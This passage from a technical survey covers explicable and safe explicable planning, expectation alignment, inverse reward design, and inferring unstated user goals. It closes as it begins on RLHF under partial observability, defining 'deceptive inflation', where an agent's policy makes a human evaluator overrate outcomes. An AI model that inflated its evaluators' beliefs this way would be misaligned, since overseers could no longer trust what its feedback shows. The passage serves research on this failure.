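$$-D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_H) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\sum_t \big(\log T_H + \log \pi_H - \log T - \log \pi\big)\right]$$

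because ρ cancels and the logarithm turns the products into sums. Only the first two terms depend on the person. Gong and Zhang combine them into a surrogate reward, u_H = log T_H + log π_H. On average, the other two terms equal the entropy of the dynamics, H_T, and of the agent's policy, H_π, where entropy measures how unpredictable something is. Adding the agent's own reward r and discounting every term, which makes the formula an approximation, gives the objective

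$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r + \lambda\,(u_H + H_T + H_\pi)\big)\right]$$

The weight λ sets how much explicability counts. With this form, nobody has to work out the person's beliefs and expected policy separately, because the algorithm fits u_H directly to people's answers about which of two short clips they find more expected.

This measure reflects surprising outcomes as well as surprising choices. Suppose the person in the box example gives a spill at A a 1 in 1,000 chance, and so scores A at 9.8, and expects policies according to the noisy-rationality formula with β = 2. The divergence is then 0.17 for a robot that always uses A and 3.63 for one that always uses B, so A is much more explicable. If the person thinks a spill at A is impossible, the divergence for A is infinite, because the robot sometimes does cause a spill there. B is then more explicable,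 even though the person is more confident in A than before.

Gong and Zhang tested the method in simulated worlds where a synthetic observer wrongly thought that the agent would slip on ice but could easily cross sand. When crossing sand reduced the agent's reward only slightly, it took the sandy route that the observer expected and earned 92.4, against 93.3 for an agent trained on its reward alone. When it was likely to get stuck in sand, it took the icy route and earned 96.8. An alternative method that multiplied the probabilities from two policies, one trained on the reward and one on the observer's expectations, averaged −179 in that world.

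They also ran a study with a simulated car on a sleety road, where the car in front suddenly slows. Of the 14 participants who gave valid training feedback, 12 expected the brakes to work well despite the sleet. A car trained only on its reward immediately changed lanes, and one trained only on feedback braked and came dangerously close to the car in front. The explicable car braked first and then changed lanes. Eleven new participants gave it an average rating of 7.6 out of 10, against 5.9 for the car that only braked and 5.0 for the one that immediately changed lanes. The sample is small, and the ratings are poor evidence of safety because the most dangerous car came second.

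### Adding the two scores

Hanni and colleagues use believed return as the measure of explicability, which follows from their assumption that the observer is rational. The planner needs the human's whole model to calculate it, but no longer needs a separate measure of distance. In the box example, A has an explicability of 10 and B has 8.

One could then give the believed return a weight w and add it to the return in the agent's model, much as Zhang and colleagues add cost and distance. With a 5% risk of a spill, A scores 0 + 10w and B scores 8 + 8w, so A scores higher when w is greater than 4. A designer who set w to 5 to make the robot more agreeable would have it put the box beside the full cup every time.

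A weight doesn't limit the true loss, because the agent will accept any loss smaller than w times the gain in believed return. The more strongly a person favours a bad policy, the more true return the agent will give up to follow it. The right weight, like β, also depends on the units. If the person's scores were out of 100, the agent would choose A once w passed 0.4. Gong and Zhang chose λ by hand for each of their simulated worlds, with values between 2.0 and 2.8.

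Hanni and colleagues criticise earlier methods for not limiting the loss. This is true of the weighted formulas, but Kulkarni and colleagues' search already discards any plan above a maximum cost, and Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing the most explicable plan among those whose cost is within a certain amount of the minimum. Neither group presents the limit as a safety test, and Kulkarni and colleagues set theirs high so that the search would include the most explicable plans.

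### A limit that holds from every state

Hanni and colleagues make the limit part of the problem, which they call safe explicable planning. The agent looks for a policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}(s) \ge d\,V^{*}(s) \ \text{ for every state } s$$

J_H(π) is the believed return, V^π(s) is the policy's return in the agent's model starting from state s, and V*(s) is the best possible return from there. The safety bound d is greater than 0 and at most 1.

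Placing the box at B always earns 8, the most the robot can earn when the cup is full, so with d at 0.9 a policy must earn at least 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Placing the box at A earns 0, so the robot uses B. If a steadier arm cut the risk of a spill to 1.25%, A would earn 10 − 0.0125 × 200 = 7.5. The robot would then choose A because it meets the bound and the person expects it, although B earns half a point more. The table compares the bound with two weights for a person who thinks the cup is empty.

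| Risk of a spill at A | Return of A | Better place | Choice with w = 1 | Choice with w = 5 | Choice with d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9 | A | A | A | A |
| 1.25% | 7.5 | B | A | A | A |
| 1.8% | 6.4 | B | A | A | B |
| 5% | 0 | B | B | A | B |
| 10% | −10 | B | B | B | B |

The safety test uses only the agent's model, so it still works if the researcher has badly misjudged the person's beliefs. The agent's behaviour would then match the person's expectations less well, but its return would stay above the limit.

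Requiring the limit to hold from every state matters when danger is rare. Suppose the cup is full in 1 handover out of 100, and the robot can see when it is. Always using A earns an average of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9, which is 99% of the best possible average, 9.98. At d = 0.9, this policy would pass a test of the average, but it fails the test from the state in which the cup is full. Hanni and colleagues also point out that the limit holds at every step while the agent acts.

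Having two models makes this problem harder than an ordinary constrained MDP, in which an agent maximises one total while keeping another within a limit. Standard methods solve constrained MDPs by choosing how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. In safe explicable planning, the same policy has one set of these frequencies under the real dynamics and another under the dynamics the person believes in.

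### Searching for allowed policies

There may be no single best policy. Suppose a person expects a robot to make two detours, each of which lowers its return by about 6% of the best possible return. With d at 0.9, the robot can make either detour but not both. If it starts at the beginning of the route, making the first detour may please the person more, but if it starts halfway, it can only make the second. Hanni and colleagues say that one policy dominates another if its believed return is at least as high from every state and higher from at least one. The Pareto set contains the allowed policies that no other allowed policy dominates.

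To find it, they first remove actions that no allowed policy could use. For each action in each state, they calculate the agent's return if it takes that action once and then acts optimally. If even this return is below the share d of the best return, every policy that takes that action in that state breaks the limit. The remaining policies include all the allowed ones, but also some that break the limit because several small losses add up, as the two detours do.

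The exact search then works as follows:

1. Start from the best policy in the agent's model, which always passes when returns are positive.
2. Change one action in one state to an action that is no better for the agent, and repeat this for each resulting policy.
3. Abandon a branch as soon as a policy falls below the limit from any state. Further changes can't raise its return, so nothing beyond that point can pass.
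4. Keep the policies that no other policy found so far dominates in the human's model.

Hanni and colleagues prove that the exact search finds the whole Pareto set, because a chain of such changes leads from the starting policy to every allowed one. Their greedy search also starts from the agent's best policy, but it makes changes that keep or raise the believed return and stay within the limit, stopping when it finds no more improvements. They argue that it always ends in the Pareto set, but it can stop before reaching a better policy if getting there takes two changes and, made alone, one would break the limit and the other would lower the believed return.

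They tested the searches in two cliff worlds and a cave. In the cliff worlds, the agent can walk safely along the edge, but the human thinks it might slip. In the cave, the agent collects coins worth 30 each and earns 100 for leaving, but loses 100 if it meets a monster called the wumpus. The human wrongly thinks the agent's moves are unreliable, so going near the wumpus looks risky to the human. The table shows how many policies each search examined with d at 0.9, and how long it took on a laptop.

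| World | Possible policies | Exact search, no actions removed | Exact search | Greedy search | Pareto set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cliff | 4.3 billion | 169,000 (102 min) | 149,000 (90 min) | 19 (0.01 min) | 3 |
| Large cliff | 1 million | 2,268 (25 min) | 2,060 (25 min) | 27 (0.4 min) | 2 |
| Cave | 1.1 billion | 24,000 (359 min) | 729 (42 min) | 5 (0.2 min) | 197 |

The large cliff world has 301 states and the cave has 2,116, far too many to search directly. Hanni and colleagues sorted them into 10 and 15 groups, respectively, and made the agent take the same action in every state within a group. The guarantees then hold only if the states in a group call for the same action. Removing actions helped greatly in the cave but barely in the cliff worlds. A looser limit makes the exact search slower. In the small cliff world, the search took 0.3 minutes with d at 1 and 164 minutes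 with d at 0.85.

The agent's best policy in the cave collected both coins while staying near the wumpus. The human expected the agent to keep away and collect only one. With d at 0.9, the exact search found a policy that took a longer path, stayed away from the wumpus and still collected both. Hanni and colleagues had to add another criterion, the average distance from the wumpus, to pick this policy from the 197 in the Pareto set.

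They also had a robot bring a napkin to a person at a table. She expected it beside her plate, but a vase of water was in the way. The robot's best policy was to leave the napkin by the vase, further from her. With d at 0.85, it drove its base closer to her and put the napkin by the plate. With the looser limit of 0.80, it handled the hazard itself, moving the vase aside before putting the napkin by the plate. The researchers wrote the human models for these experiments, so the experiments are a better test of the searches than of whether real people would expect the behaviour.

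### Learned policies and separate safety limits

*Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) adapts the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The agent maximises a surrogate reward like Gong and Zhang's, so it doesn't need the human's full model. It must also earn at least a fixed return d₀ on its own task and keep each kind of safety cost below its own limit. The method drops the two entropy terms, so the agent seeks the trajectories people most expect instead of trying to match the whole distribution of trajectories they expect.

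With separate limits, designers don't have to decide how much reward to subtract for an accident. The paper cites earlier results showing that when designers subtract a weighted safety penalty from the reward, the agent's behaviour is very sensitive to the weight. In the box example, designers could instead allow at most 1 spill in 1,000 handovers and require a return of at least 7 for convenience, leaving spills out of the score. A robot with a 1.25% risk of a spill would then have to use B, even though A passes the single test at d = 0.9.

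In one simulation, the user knew that vases were fragile but not that certain areas of the floor were hazardous. Agents trained without safety limits, either on the surrogate reward alone or on Gong and Zhang's objective, crossed the hazardous areas. The new method avoided them and kept further from the vases than the agent's own best policy did. This comparison mainly shows that safety limits help, since the other two explicable methods had none.

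In a second simulation, every method had a safety limit. The user expected the agent to press two buttons on its way to a goal, while the agent's task was just to get there efficiently. The new method pressed one button and scored nearly as well on its task as an agent that went straight to the goal. A version of Gong and Zhang's method also pressed one button, but took a longer path. The results are averages over only three training runs.

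The researchers then had a robot arm pass cups to a person, with a glass of liquid in the way. The person expected each cup to be placed close by, but putting it there directly would have tipped the glass. With the new method, the robot gently pushed the glass aside before delivering the cup. With Gong and Zhang's method and a safety limit, it first picked up the glass and moved it, which took more effort. In all these tests, Hanni and colleagues assumed the agent had already learned the surrogate reward.

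The 2025 method gives a weaker guarantee in one respect, because its limits apply to averages over the starting states. If the cup is full in 1 handover out of 100 and the risk is then 5%, a robot that always uses A will spill once in 2,000 handovers on average. It would meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 despite using A even when the cup is full. The method is also meant to keep the agent safe during training, but its updates are approximate and can overshoot a limit, after which it steers the agent back.

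### What the bound can and cannot protect

Hanni and colleagues leave the choice of d to the designer's experience, but suggest a way to estimate it. In one cliff world, the best route along the edge earns 94, the longest safe detour earns 90, and falling off earns much less. A bound of 90/94, or about 0.957, would therefore allow every safe detour and exclude the falls. This works if the designer knows which behaviour is dangerous and its returns are clearly separated from those of safe behaviour. The box example has no such gap, because the return of A falls smoothly as the risk rises.

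The meaning of d also depends on where the scale of rewards starts. Suppose the designers of the box robot add 100 points to every handover. This doesn't change which place is better or by how much. But with a 5% risk of a spill, A now scores 100 and B scores 108. At d = 0.9 the threshold is 97.2, so A passes.

If they subtract 10 points instead, A scores −10 and B scores −2. The threshold is 0.9 × −2 = −1.8, so even B, the best policy available, fails. For any d below 1, a multiplied bound excludes every policy when the best return is negative. Since the limit must hold from every state, one state where the best return is negative is enough to rule out every policy. Many tasks have negative returns, for instance when each step is penalized for the energy it uses and reaching the goal earns nothing.

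A designer could avoid this by limiting the loss to a fixed number of points. Allowing a loss of 0.8 gives the same threshold of 7.2 in the original example, and adding a constant to every return does not change which policies are acceptable. The fixed minimum return in Safe Explicable Policy Search also works with negative returns, but someone has to know what return the agent can achieve and adjust the minimum if the scale changes.

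Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that their bound assumes unsafe behaviour has a low return, and they leave other safety criteria, such as how much the results vary, to later work. But a policy can also have a low return because it is slow or inconvenient. If the cup is empty, A scores 10 and B scores 8, so at d = 0.9 the threshold is 9 and B fails, even though it endangers nobody. Someone who wrongly thinks the cup is full will then see the robot put the box beside it. B would have reassured them and scored 2 points less.

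The bound limits only losses in the engineered reward, so it can exclude the safe choice. If the designers left spills out of that reward, B again fails the bound at d = 0.9, even when the cup is full. Suppose the person can see that the cup is full and correctly expects the robot to use B, the safe place. The robot will still use A, because the bound has ruled out B. A separate limit on spills would prevent this, but someone would have to think of including it.

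## Rewards that are right in the human's model and wrong in the world

The safety bound relies on the engineered reward, which Mechergui and Sreedharan do not trust. In their framework, expectation alignment, a user has requirements about where the agent should and should not go, and writes a reward meant to achieve them. The agent should satisfy the requirements in the real world, even if that earns it less of the written reward.

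In their main example, the supervisor has confused two switches. The agent can press either switch at the start, and it cannot act again once it reaches the safe or the unsafe end state. Suppose the supervisor wants the agent to reach the safe state and thinks switch 1 leads there, when switch 2 does.

### From requirements to a reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan express requirements as limits on occupancy frequency, which measures how often a policy visits a state, with later visits counting for less:

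$$x^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

If γ is 0.9, an agent that immediately presses a switch and then stays in an end state has a frequency of 1 for the start state and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for the end state. The frequencies of all states always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, so multiplying them by 1 − γ gives shares of 10% and 90%. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of each pair's frequency times its reward.

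An expectation set is a list of requirements, each consisting of a set of states, a relation such as "=" or ">", and a number between 0 and 1. The supervisor's set has two requirements, that the safe end have a frequency above 0 and that the unsafe end have a frequency equal to 0. Mechergui and Sreedharan chose this form because it covers both goals and things to avoid and allows requirements about probabilities. They don't assume that people think in such numbers.

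Given a model and a reward, the planning function returns every policy that the human thinks the agent might follow. The simplest version returns all policies that are optimal in the human's model. The remaining definitions differ in whose dynamics they use.

| Term | Condition | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Human-sufficient reward | Every policy the human thinks the agent might choose meets every requirement | Human's |
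| Misspecified reward | The reward is human-sufficient, but at least one policy that is optimal for the agent breaks a requirement | Real |
| Expectation-aligned policy | The policy meets every requirement | Real |

If the supervisor offers 1 point for pressing switch 1, the reward is human-sufficient, because pressing switch 1 leads the agent to the safe end in the supervisor's model. The reward is also misspecified, because pressing it actually leads the agent to the unsafe end. Pressing switch 2 is expectation-aligned, although it earns no points.

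A requirement can also set the separate limit on spills that the box robot needed. If that limit is 0, a one-in-a-million chance of a spill breaks it just as a 5% chance does, so a person who would accept a tiny risk needs a limit slightly above 0.

### Is there a true reward?

Mechergui and Sreedharan use the switches example to prove their first theorem, that for some pairs of models and some requirements, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. They conclude that it no longer makes sense to talk about a true reward. On their account, the supervisor regards the reward he or she wrote as the true one, and would reject any reward that made the real agent succeed.

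The proof depends on what the reward can refer to. Their definition attaches rewards to a state and an action. Since the agent cannot act in the end states, only the rewards for pressing each switch count. The supervisor has to give switch 1 the higher reward, and the real agent then presses it. A reward for the state that the agent reaches avoids the problem:

| Reward | Choice and result in the supervisor's model | Choice and result in reality |
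|---|---|---|
| 1 for pressing switch 1 | Switch 1, safe end | Switch 1, unsafe end |
| 1 for reaching the safe end | Switch 1, safe end | Switch 2, safe end |

The second reward is human-sufficient and not misspecified, so the example with the switches doesn't prove the theorem for rewards on states, which Mechergui and Sreedharan use in their experiments.

A different example does prove it for such rewards. Suppose a courier robot has to visit the mailroom and the office. The user thinks it can reach the office directly or through the mailroom, and that it cannot stay in the mailroom. In reality, the only route goes through the mailroom, and the robot can stay there indefinitely. In both models, it stays in the office once it arrives. Let each step in the mailroom earn m and each step in the office earn f. In the user's model, going through the mailroom replaces one step worth f with one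 worth m, so the user needs m to be greater than f. But the real robot will then stay in the mailroom forever. It is sure to leave only if f is greater than m, so no choice of m and f works in both models.

Even here, a reward that depends on the robot's earlier steps would work. If each step in the office earned 1 only after a visit to the mailroom, the robot would visit both rooms in either model. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention that one can do this by expanding the state description to record where the agent has been. The theorem is therefore about what a given type of reward can express, and it doesn't show that a confused user has no true reward.

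Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study these limits. They treat a reward as a way of conveying a task to an agent and ask which tasks a reward without memory can convey. Such a reward cannot convey "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where always going north, south, east or west should all be acceptable and everything else should be worse. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. However, their tasks specify which policies are acceptable, and that list stays the same in every environment. The supervisor's requirement specifies outcomes, so it calls for switch 1 in one model and switch 2 in the other. Their theorem therefore doesn't apply to the switches and can't save the argument.

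A practical objection to the written reward is that the supervisor cannot discover, by thinking through the consequences, that one of the two rewards in the table is dangerous, because both produce the same behaviour in the supervisor's model. Rewarding the switch treats a means as an end. The requirement "reach the safe end" carries over to the real world because it doesn't specify how the agent gets there. Marklund and colleagues warn, however, that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult even for future systems.

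### Treating the written reward as evidence

According to Mechergui and Sreedharan, their theorem also rules out inverse reward design. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for designers who write a reward with particular situations in mind. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward gives lava no sensible value, and a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through lava.

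Inverse reward design interprets the written reward in the world for which Alice wrote it. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a reward the better the resulting behaviour would be, by her true objective, in that world:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}$$

w̃ lists the weights in the reward she wrote, such as the penalty for each step on grass, and w lists the weights in her true objective. M̃ is the world where she expects the robot to operate. φ̃ counts how much grass, dirt and so on the robot would cross there, on average, if it followed the written reward. As in other noisily rational models, β measures how reliably she chooses well. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true objective.

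Alice's expected world contains no lava, so every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there, and the robot cannot tell from her reward how much she minds lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of possible objectives and plan for the worst one in the sample, so it avoids lava even though nobody told it to. If the robot averaged over the possible objectives instead, it would ignore its uncertainty and plan as if the average weight were correct.

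Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on grids. The training grids were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the cells in the test grids. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In the simpler tests, the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain. In the harder ones, it had only 50 raw measurements per cell and no signal for lava. The robot still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to the measurements, but did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target. The researchers also point out a drawback, which is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

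The switches do not make this method fail in the way Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest, because M̃ is the world as the designer pictures it and can include a supervisor's false beliefs. Suppose the supervisor has offered a point for switch 1, and the robot considers two possible objectives, pressing switch 1 and reaching the safe end. In the supervisor's model the two always go together, so the written reward is equally good evidence for both. In reality one can happen without the other, and the robot can recognize that it doesn't know which one the supervisor meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a similar case, in which two sensors agreed in training and disagreed in the test. Their robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. No such compromise is available with the switches, so the robot should ask the supervisor which objective they meant.

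Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to using inverse reward design well, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the method in this direction. A narrower objection remains, because inverse reward design can find only objectives of the types it considers. If it considers only rewards for pressing switches or, for the courier, only rewards without memory, no candidate works in both models and more evidence won't help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that designers make random errors, and leave systematic ones to later work. A false belief is a systematic error, which the method can correct only if someone supplies the belief as part of M̃.

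### Working back from the reward to the requirements

The agent doesn't know the user's requirements, so it has to infer them from the written reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan give an algorithm for users who have goal states the agent must visit and forbidden states it must never enter. The algorithm assumes that the agent knows the human's model, perhaps through methods that learn people's beliefs about dynamics, and that the human expects the agent to follow one of the optimal policies in that model.

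The algorithm identifies possible goals and forbidden states by looking at where the reward would lead the agent in the human's model. It doesn't simply treat high-reward states as goals and low-reward states as forbidden, because people also put hints about strategy into rewards and leave out states that they think the agent is certain to reach or could never reach. The human would have rejected the reward if any optimal policy in their model entered a forbidden state or missed a goal. The possible goals are therefore the states that every optimal policy visits, and the possibly forbidden states are those that none visits.

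Linear programs, which maximise a sum subject to linear constraints, can compile both lists. The variables are the occupancy frequencies x(s, a), and one constraint per state makes them consistent with the human's dynamics T_H:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \delta(s,s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,T_H(s',a',s)$$

The term δ(s, s₀) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other state. Another constraint requires the total reward to equal the maximum possible, so only optimal policies qualify. To test a state, one program maximizes how often it is visited. If the maximum is 0, the state is possibly forbidden. A second program requires the visit frequency to be 0, and if it has no solution, the state is a possible goal.

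Suppose a robot starts in the kitchen of a house with six rooms:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Hall | Study |
| Nursery | Lounge | Library |

Rooms that share a wall have a door between them. The user wants the robot in the study and out of the nursery, where a baby is asleep. They offer 1 point for each step in the study, because they think the robot will go through the hall. But the door between the hall and the study is locked. The shortest open routes go through the lounge and the library, and the robot can reach the lounge through either the hall or the nursery. The reward is misspecified because these two routes are equally long, so an optimal robot might wake the baby.

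In the user's model, every optimal policy visits the kitchen, the hall and the study, and none visits the other rooms. The robot looks for a policy in the real house that visits those three rooms and avoids the rest. It cannot find one, because it has to cross the lounge and the library to reach the study. It asks whether it must avoid those two rooms, and the user says no. The robot can then go through the hall, lounge and library to the study. It doesn't need to ask about the nursery, because its route avoids it. If the user had said that the library was forbidden, the robot would have reported that it could not meet the requirements.

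Another linear program finds the conflicts, this time using the real dynamics. It gives each listed state s a variable d_s, which is at least 0 and measures how far the policy falls short there:

$$\min \sum_s d_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(s) - d_s = 0 \ \text{(possibly forbidden)}, \qquad x(s) + d_s \ge 0 \ \text{(possible goal)}$$

The robot asks about states where d_s is positive. The constraint for forbidden states works as intended, since any visit to one makes d_s positive. The printed constraint for goals excludes nothing, because neither x(s) nor d_s can be negative. A robot could walk back and forth between the kitchen and the hall forever and satisfy it with every d_s at 0. The algorithm would stop without asking anything, and the robot would never reach the study. The paper also prints "at least 0" for goals the user has confirmed.

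The 0 is probably meant to be a small positive number, because linear programs cannot use a strict "greater than". With 0.01, the program flags the lounge and the library as described above. But the requirement is still weak. When γ is 0.9, a robot that goes straight to the study and stays there has a frequency of 6.56 for the study, so a robot that made the trip in only 1 run out of 600 would still pass. A designer could fix this by choosing the passing policy that visits the goals most often.

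### How well the algorithm worked

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five types of grid, each in four sizes, with five random layouts per size. They made the human's model by slightly altering the real one. In the walkway grids, for instance, the human did not know about a moving walkway that the robot could use. The table shows averages for the largest grid of each type.

| Grid | Size | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Requirements broken by the inverse-reward-design baseline |
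|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

Across all sizes, the average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.3, far below the number of cells. A rival method that chooses questions to limit the worst possible regret solved none of the problems within 30 minutes, because the number of policies it has to compute grows exponentially.

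The comparison with inverse reward design is less informative. Mechergui and Sreedharan left out that method's probability calculation. Their baseline gave every possible goal a high reward and every possibly forbidden state a negative one, then planned with those rewards. It did not plan for the worst case, and it could not ask questions, while the new algorithm received correct answers whenever it asked. The broken requirements therefore reflect the lack of answers more than any weakness in the original method.

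The researchers simulated the answers by looking up whether a state was really a goal or forbidden, so no people took part. They derive a guarantee that the algorithm never breaks a requirement, but the guarantee also depends on a working goal constraint. In an appendix, they extend the method to humans who expect policies slightly worse than optimal. The lists of possibly forbidden states and possible goals then both grow, because one sufficiently likely policy is enough to put a state on the first list by avoiding it or on the second by visiting it.

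### What a mistaken plan reveals

Mechergui and Sreedharan had already studied a simpler version of the problem in *Goal Alignment*, where the result of every action is certain and the user states a goal instead of a reward. In their example, a user asks a robot for a cup of tea. The quickest plan uses the poor tea leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, but the user has good leaves in mind. The user suggests that the robot fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea, not knowing that the robot cannot climb ladders.

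The plan is useless as an instruction, but it is still evidence about the goal. The robot simulates the plan in the user's model and lists everything that would be true at the end: there is tea, it contains good leaves, the ladder is by the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder. If the user's plan would satisfy them in their own model, everything they want is on this list. If the robot can make the whole list true with another plan, it can do so without asking the user anything. Otherwise it has to find out which items matter.

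To decide what to ask, the robot estimates how likely each item f is to be part of the real goal:

$$P(f \in \text{goal}) \propto e^{-\beta\,\lvert C(\pi_H) - C(\pi_f)\rvert}$$

C(π_H) is the length of the user's plan, and C(π_f) is the length of the shortest plan in the user's model that achieves both the stated goal and f. The user's plan would be oddly long if they only wanted tea. Wanting good leaves and wanting to use the ladder would explain the length equally well, so both items get a high probability. The robot then chooses questions based on these probabilities and on how much an answer would help it decide whether the goal is achievable.

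The wording of the questions matters too. Asking "Is tea all you want?" is unlikely to help, because the user left out their other preferences without noticing. A user would never think to specify that the tea should contain water, but could easily say whether they would mind if it didn't. The robot therefore asks about one item at a time. In the tea example, it asked 4.2 questions on average.

The researchers also ran the method on 25 standard planning problems, removing one part of each goal and randomly deleting some of the conditions and effects of actions from the human's model. In 13 problems, the robot found a suitable plan without asking anything. The method saved few questions in the five problems about stacking blocks. In one of them, the robot asked an average of 6.4 out of 7 possible questions. Here too, they simulated the user's answers.

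### Requirements that seem too obvious to mention

People also leave out things they think the agent cannot avoid doing. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tourist who asks an agent for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and assumes that any route will cross the river and pass through the city centre, which they would like to see. They don't mention the centre, so the agent sends them by metro and they don't see it.

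Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every path from the start to the goal passes through it. They assume that the user's unstated goals are all bottlenecks in the user's model. Mechergui and Sreedharan's rule, by contrast, considers only optimal policies. In the six-room house, every optimal policy in the user's model passes through the hall, so the hall is a possible goal under their rule. But the hall is not a bottleneck, because the user knows the robot could take the longer route through the nursery.

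The method does not need to know exactly what the user believes:

1. Collect the models that the user might have. This can be every possible model over the same states.
2. In each one, treat every possible result of an action as something the agent could choose. This keeps the bottlenecks the same and leaves a finite number of models to check.
3. Test each state by giving the goal a reward and the state a larger penalty. If the best policy still has a positive value, it has found a way round, so the state is not a bottleneck.
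4. Work out which combinations of the remaining states the agent can visit on its way to the goal in the real world.
5. Ask the user about individual states until the agent either has a policy that visits all those still in question or knows that no policy can do what the user wants.

Tulli and colleagues require every successful run to pass through all the unstated goals. They plan which questions to ask the user with a separate MDP that penalizes each question. They argue that it is best to ask first about the states the agent cannot reach, because if the user needs one of these, there is no point in asking anything else.

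A version of the paper that Tulli and colleagues released in 2025 assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely answers, and the result depends on that assumption. Suppose the agent cannot reach a ferry landing, and can visit a market or a church but not both. The user has a 99% chance of wanting the market, 99% of wanting the church and 1% of wanting the landing. If the agent asks about the market and the church first, it finishes after about 2.0 questions on average, compared with about 3.0 if it asks about the landing first.

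In simulations on an 8-by-8 maze, the method asked 3.2 questions on average, against 11.6 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. In a grid divided into four rooms, both averaged 3.2 questions. Preparing the questions took over five minutes on these grids, which is slow for a space with only 64 cells.

Tulli and colleagues then compared the two styles of questioning in a study with 54 people. Each participant imagined wanting either a museum tour that passed the port or a coffee made with dark roast beans. They answered an exhaustive set of questions from one robot (22 for the tour or 5 for the coffee) and a single question from the other, then watched videos of both robots at work. When asked which robot they would buy, 68.5% chose the one that asked a single question (p = 0.009). The preference was clear for the tour (71.4%) but not statistically significant for the coffee (65.4%).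 The result shows that people dislike long questionnaires, but because the researchers supplied the wishes, it does not show that the method finds wishes people really have.

The study also casts doubt on an assumption all these methods share, that users answer correctly. Participants gave the answers needed for the best outcome only 68.1% of the time, and nearly everyone was wrong on questions about loading the coffee beans. Tulli and colleagues see the errors as a sign that people's models differ from the robot's. But at that rate, if errors were independent, three answers in a row would all be right only about 32% of the time, and an agent that trusted them would often end up with the wrong requirements.

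An agent can sometimes find unstated requirements by examining its environment instead of asking. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) tests this with a benchmark called TiGanEval, in which a simulated user doesn't know some of a task's requirements, but the agent could discover all of them from the environment. Leading AI agents generally failed to discover them. Neither showing the agents the consequences of their work nor having them plan first solved the problem, and most failures came from mishandling evidence already in the project.

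## When the human scores outcomes they cannot fully see

A person can judge an agent after it has acted instead of stating requirements in advance. In RLHF, an algorithm fits a reward function to such judgements, usually choices between two behaviours. The agent then learns by trial and error to maximise that reward.

When people judge an action afterwards, they rely on what they think happened. They can misjudge the outcome even if they understand the dynamics correctly. For example, someone may know that a box at place A carries a 5% risk of a spill, find the box within easy reach and approve, without noticing the water running towards the wiring.

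### Scoring a belief about what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only part of what the agent sees. Each state of the world produces an observation, such as a line in a log. From the whole sequence of observations o, the person forms a belief B(s|o), which gives a probability to each sequence of states s that might have occurred. They score what they saw by averaging over this belief:

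$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s'), \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\left[G_{\text{obs}}(s)\right]$$

G(s) is the return that a sequence earns under the true objective, o(s) is what the person sees of it, and J_obs is the average of the person's scores, G_obs, over the sequences that policy π might produce. The person chooses between two behaviours by the noisy-rationality formula, with G_obs in place of the true return.

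Standard RLHF assumes that the person saw everything, so it treats G_obs as the true return. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and observations that contain no randomness, standard RLHF trains the agent to maximise J_obs. J_obs is a believed return, but it differs slightly from that of someone predicting the future, because the real dynamics determine how often each outcome occurs and the person's beliefs determine only how good it looks.

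J_obs equals the true return J if the person knows the agent's policy and the real dynamics, and reasons by Bayes' rule. Such a person could give correct feedback on average without observing the agent, by calculating the policy's expected return. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. An evaluator who compares clips from an agent in training rarely knows its policy, which keeps changing.

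### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which the person overrates it, and the underestimation error is the amount by which they underrate it:

$$E^{+}(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

Averaging these over what a policy does gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Lang and colleagues use them to define two faults that a policy can have relative to a reference policy:

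- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher believed return.
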